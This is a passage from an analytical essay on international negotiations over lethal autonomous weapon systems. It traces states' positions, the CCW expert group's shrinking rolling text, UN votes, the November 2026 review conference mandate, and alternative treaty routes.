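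Voluntary texts can also influence how states understand the law. In 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will, the American delegation cited the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies. The example was apt because Switzerland and the ICRC had initiated that document. Switzerland nevertheless answered that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them.

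National policy can be stricter in daily practice than a treaty. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023, senior officials must approve most new kinds of AWS before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking anyone, and no adversary has to follow it.

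Russia has not accepted voluntary measures either. In its 2026 paper, it dismissed "responsible application" of military AI as a standard by which a group of leading countries would restrain the others while keeping their own freedom of action. It called international summits on the subject "destructive". Because Russia is one of the most important reluctant powers, its position weakens the argument that such powers will accept a non-binding text.

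American policy has moved a little. The US State Department (2023) said it was not the right time to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and the 2024 submission repeated this. In September 2026 the American delegate described the work needed to develop an instrument, including explaining more closely how IHL applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share how they meet their legal obligations, but did not say that the instrument should be binding. Two months later Edwards reported that the United States was still likely to oppose talks on a binding treaty.

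The argument that voluntary measures work sooner is persuasive. The political declaration attracted its supporters in about fifteen months, while the GGE had been meeting since 2017. But states can adopt both voluntary measures and a treaty. The ICRC said in 2021 that declarations, technical standards and good practice could complement a treaty, and Switzerland is open to combining legal and political commitments. Voluntary measures alone would let each state keep its own interpretation of the law on sentry guns and on trucks near towns.

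### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

Singapore accepts the aim of a binding treaty but questions whether it would work. In September 2026 its delegate said many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but warned against adopting one prematurely. The delegate argued that the treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most significant capabilities stayed out. South Korea also wanted all the major states involved.

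The ICRC's best reply is the landmine ban, which it considers a success although several military powers stayed out. But it admits that those powers' reluctance to give up mines before their potential adversaries do has made mines harder to eliminate. States would have the same fear about autonomous weapons. Ukraine, for example, is unlikely to renounce a drone that keeps working when jammed while Russia keeps one. The ban on blinding lasers does not help the ICRC here, because the United States had already dropped its opposition when states adopted it.

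Singapore's objection is therefore convincing as a forecast about present wars, but less convincing as a reason to wait. If a treaty is worth negotiating only once the main military powers support it, those powers can decide its contents or prevent it by staying away. The Philippines made a related point, saying that the issue should not be mainly a matter for the great military powers. A treaty among willing states could at least settle what their own forces may use and give other states a standard to join later.

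India does not want rules to stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research, and it says that states face different security realities. The ICRC can reply that earlier bans were narrow enough to leave related technology alone, since armies still have anti-vehicle mines and lasers for use against equipment. That reply is less reassuring about software than about weapons that strike objects, because a program that finds people in earthquake rubble has much in common with one that finds soldiers in a trench. Stigma is also one of the few ways a treaty can affect states outside it, so campaigners who hope a ban will embarrass non-members are counting on much the same effect that India wants to avoid.

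### Where the reluctant states differ

| State | Position on new law | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its form of control |
| United States | Not yet | States should first clarify existing law and look for gaps |
| India | Wants more deliberation | Rules should not stigmatise technology or ignore security needs |
| Israel | Wants more discussion | The text agreed in 2026 leaves the legal form open |
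| Singapore | In favour in principle | The states with significant capabilities should join |
| China | Supports developing rules | Its definition of an unacceptable weapon is very narrow |

Israel's September 2026 statement did not argue against a treaty on the merits, so the evidence that Israel opposes one comes mainly from campaigners' reports. The American position could change if clarifying existing law revealed a gap. It is harder to see what would change Russia's position, since Russia objects to both binding rules and shared voluntary standards of responsible use.

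China's position is the hardest to classify. Its delegate supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* noted some years ago that campaigners counted China among the supporters of a ban, with the qualification that it opposed the use of these weapons but not their development.

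In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. China distinguished these weapons from acceptable ones, which remain under human control.

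If a ban applied only to weapons with all five characteristics, as the paper seems to intend, it would cover almost nothing. It would not cover the sentry gun, because a guard can switch it off, or the learning swarm, if its owner could recall it. A weapon that nobody can stop also endangers the army that launches it, so China could agree to ban it without giving up anything it is likely to want.

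## How to get a rule through a forum that works by consensus, 2021 to 2026

Seven months after the ICRC published its position, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their sixth review conference from 13 to 17 December 2021. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to agree on an ambitious plan for restricting some autonomous weapon systems (AWS). The United States, Russia and India doubted the need for a treaty, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block a decision to negotiate one.

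The parties settled for ten more days of talks in 2022. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with their decision, which told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures. This mandate was so vague about the intended result that almost any report would have satisfied it. States that wanted a treaty could have rejected it, but that would have left the group with no work. They accepted it, and the talks went two more years without a common draft.

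### The joint appeal and the votes in New York

On 5 October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to negotiate a binding treaty on AWS, with bans and restrictions much like those the ICRC had proposed, and to conclude it by 2026. Guterres had already set that deadline in a policy brief in July. The next review conference was also due in 2026, which made the date convenient.

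The appeal had asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, though some press reports, such as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describe that year as the deadline for launching negotiations. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, they asked only for a decision to start negotiating. In a passage that the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) quotes, they called the November review conference "the clearest path available for States to decide to move to negotiate".

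Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it in December.

| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
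| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The committee and Assembly counts differ largely because some delegations miss one of the votes, so a drop from one to the other does not mean support has collapsed. The change in the American vote is more informative. The United States supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third, in which the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

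Such a resolution is not binding, and the Assembly cannot give the GGE a mandate, but the Assembly can organise its own work. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which is why Russia and the United States set out their arguments in detail in 2024. The second resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW.

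The first committee vote may also have had some effect in Geneva. About two weeks later, the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Russia had voted against the resolution in New York but let this mandate pass. The group now had to produce a text, but nobody had promised to turn it into a treaty.

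In return, supporters accepted a slow schedule. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains that this was the group's first three-year mandate, with a report due at the review conference at the end of 2026 and preferably a year earlier. The parties adopted this schedule six weeks after the joint appeal. It meant they might not even discuss negotiations until 2026, the year the appeal had set for finishing them. The earlier date passed without a result. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes.

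### How the rolling text shrank

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised as the talks went on. He told the preparatory committee for the review conference that the group had met formally for 30 days over the three years, according to a United Nations transcript. The December 2025 draft still included a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. Delegations could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and reopen it at the end.

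In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties.

The group began its last week of meetings on 31 August 2026. On the Thursday, the chair circulated a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records his explanation of the changes. He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair kept another paragraph but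 added explanations of its terms, which some delegations complained had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law (IHL).

Switzerland called this draft the minimum for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". The text was cut further before the group adopted its report on Friday, but both countries still joined the consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

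The ICRC's August working paper listed what states should keep in the July draft and what they should add to it. Delegates' statements to the preparatory committee a week after the adoption show what happened to those requests.

| What the ICRC asked for | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Keep the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems | States kept a characterisation, based on what a system is capable of doing |
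| Keep the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | States removed it, according to the ICRC and Brazil |
| Keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control | States kept the principle and some measures, but not the rule that a human must authorise material changes to a mission or its targets |
| Keep the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability | States removed the references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and kept measures against bias |
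| Add a ban on AWS that target people | States did not add it |
| Restore the limit to targets that are military by nature | States apparently did not restore it |

Ireland also regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of legal reviews after a weapon has changed. The remaining text affirmed that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that users must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. The last point partly preserves the predictability requirement without using the word "predictability".

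In another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the characterisation covers any system with the relevant capability, whatever its designers intended. A state therefore could not exempt a sentry gun by describing its autonomous mode as secondary. But the characterisation may still be narrower than it looks, because the chair also distinguished a class of targets, such as tanks in general, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, if an officer identifies a column and a munition selects which vehicles in it to strike, the munition seems to fall outside the characterisation. The ICRC's definition would arguably include it, because nobody chose the individual vehicle.

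Delegations disagreed about whether the text kept the two-tier approach, which bans some AWS and regulates the others. France and Spain said it did, and Cuba said it did not. Both views are defensible. The text still has separate parts for prohibitions and regulations, as France and Spain said, but the prohibitions now mostly repeat general rules of IHL, and Cuba wanted bans that went beyond those rules. The two-part structure is useful because negotiators can add stricter rules to it later, but by itself it would not prohibit any of the weapons that the ICRC wants to ban beyond existing law.

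Every state has a veto under consensus, but some lose more than others by using it. If the GGE had failed, Russia would have kept the status quo, which it prefers, while Brazil would have lost the text it hoped to negotiate on. So Brazil could not credibly threaten to block a weak report. Even the ICRC, which had called the ban on unpredictable weapons essential in August, did not treat losing it as a reason to wait. It had described the elements in the July draft as "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. After the adoption it used the same phrase for the final report taken together with three years of work by the group, its chair and states. It seems to have decided that starting negotiations mattered more than the wording they started from.

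Türkiye also joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, so the states still disagreed about the purpose of the text they had agreed on.

### The conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory committee in September, many states asked for a mandate to negotiate. Ireland, Brazil and Austria wanted a new protocol, while Norway wanted the mandate to include a binding instrument as an aim but leave room for guidelines. France said it could accept negotiations but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. The ICRC stressed to delegates that the group's mandate was over.

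Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. That would have made the work more serious but delayed a decision.

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which it had used in 2023 to contest the rights of observers. This time its objections forced the parties to cancel some formal meetings. The parties spent hours of the final night on a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

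The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems over the next two years. The New Indian Express quotes Thöni as saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The decision left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

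The change of verb probably matters less than it seems. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The more serious concession was the noun "instrument", which could mean a protocol or a political declaration, whereas the cybercrime mandate specified a convention.

A mandate that doesn't specify a binding outcome can still lead to binding law. In December 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions, and less than a year later they adopted a binding protocol. The politics were easier in that case, since clearing up after a war threatens no army's current weapons. The parties failed to reach agreement on anti-vehicle mines, which armies wanted to keep.

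### Failure or progress

The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In a press release, the Swiss foreign ministry described a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) presents that press release alongside a Swissinfo report that described a bare minimum.

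The campaigners and the Swiss diplomats agree on the facts and differ mainly in what they compare the result with. The campaigners compare it with the joint appeal, which called for a treaty by the end of 2026, and by that standard the conference failed. The Swiss diplomats, who had chaired the talks and had an interest in their success, could compare it with another round of open-ended discussion. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty.

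The GGE's mandate moved slowly toward an instrument over five years. In 2021 the group was to elaborate possible measures, in 2023 elements of an instrument, and in 2026 an instrument. The 2026 mandate does not oblige Russia or the United States to accept binding rules in 2028, and either can still block the result. They gave up little beyond the option of continuing talks with no instrument in view.

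The outcome fell short of the ICRC's request for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

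### Routes around the veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to which all states are invited. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore mentioned this option in a working paper for the review conference, and Panama suggested exploring it. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and the 66 that Stop Killer Robots counted as ready to negotiate would be just enough. But a party that is ready to negotiate may still be unwilling to override Russia, and the proposal would fail if two of the 66 hesitated and no others replaced them.

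This route would let negotiations start without consensus and keep them inside the convention, but states might still need consensus to finish them. Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could try to agree on voting rules at the start, but Russia would have a respectable legal argument against those rules.

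The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, so a few states cannot block it. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. All UN members could take part, including those outside the CCW. But a treaty adopted by vote still binds only the states that join it. Russia and India abstained and have never joined, and the United States signed without ratifying.

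States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996, months after the CCW had produced its amended mines protocol, Canada invited governments to come back and sign a complete ban, which they did in December 1997. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, after a CCW review conference had failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted that treaty in May 2008. The CCW's parties kept discussing a separate cluster munitions protocol until 2011 but never adopted one.

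A treaty written by willing states is the most likely way to get a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also gives the military powers the least influence and the least reason to join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which were both made this way. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have withdrawn from the landmine treaty.

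Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments were more cautious in September. South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. India and South Korea feared that rival forums would fragment the rules. Brazil called the CCW the best path to meaningful regulation, but said the objective "cannot be indefinitely postponed".
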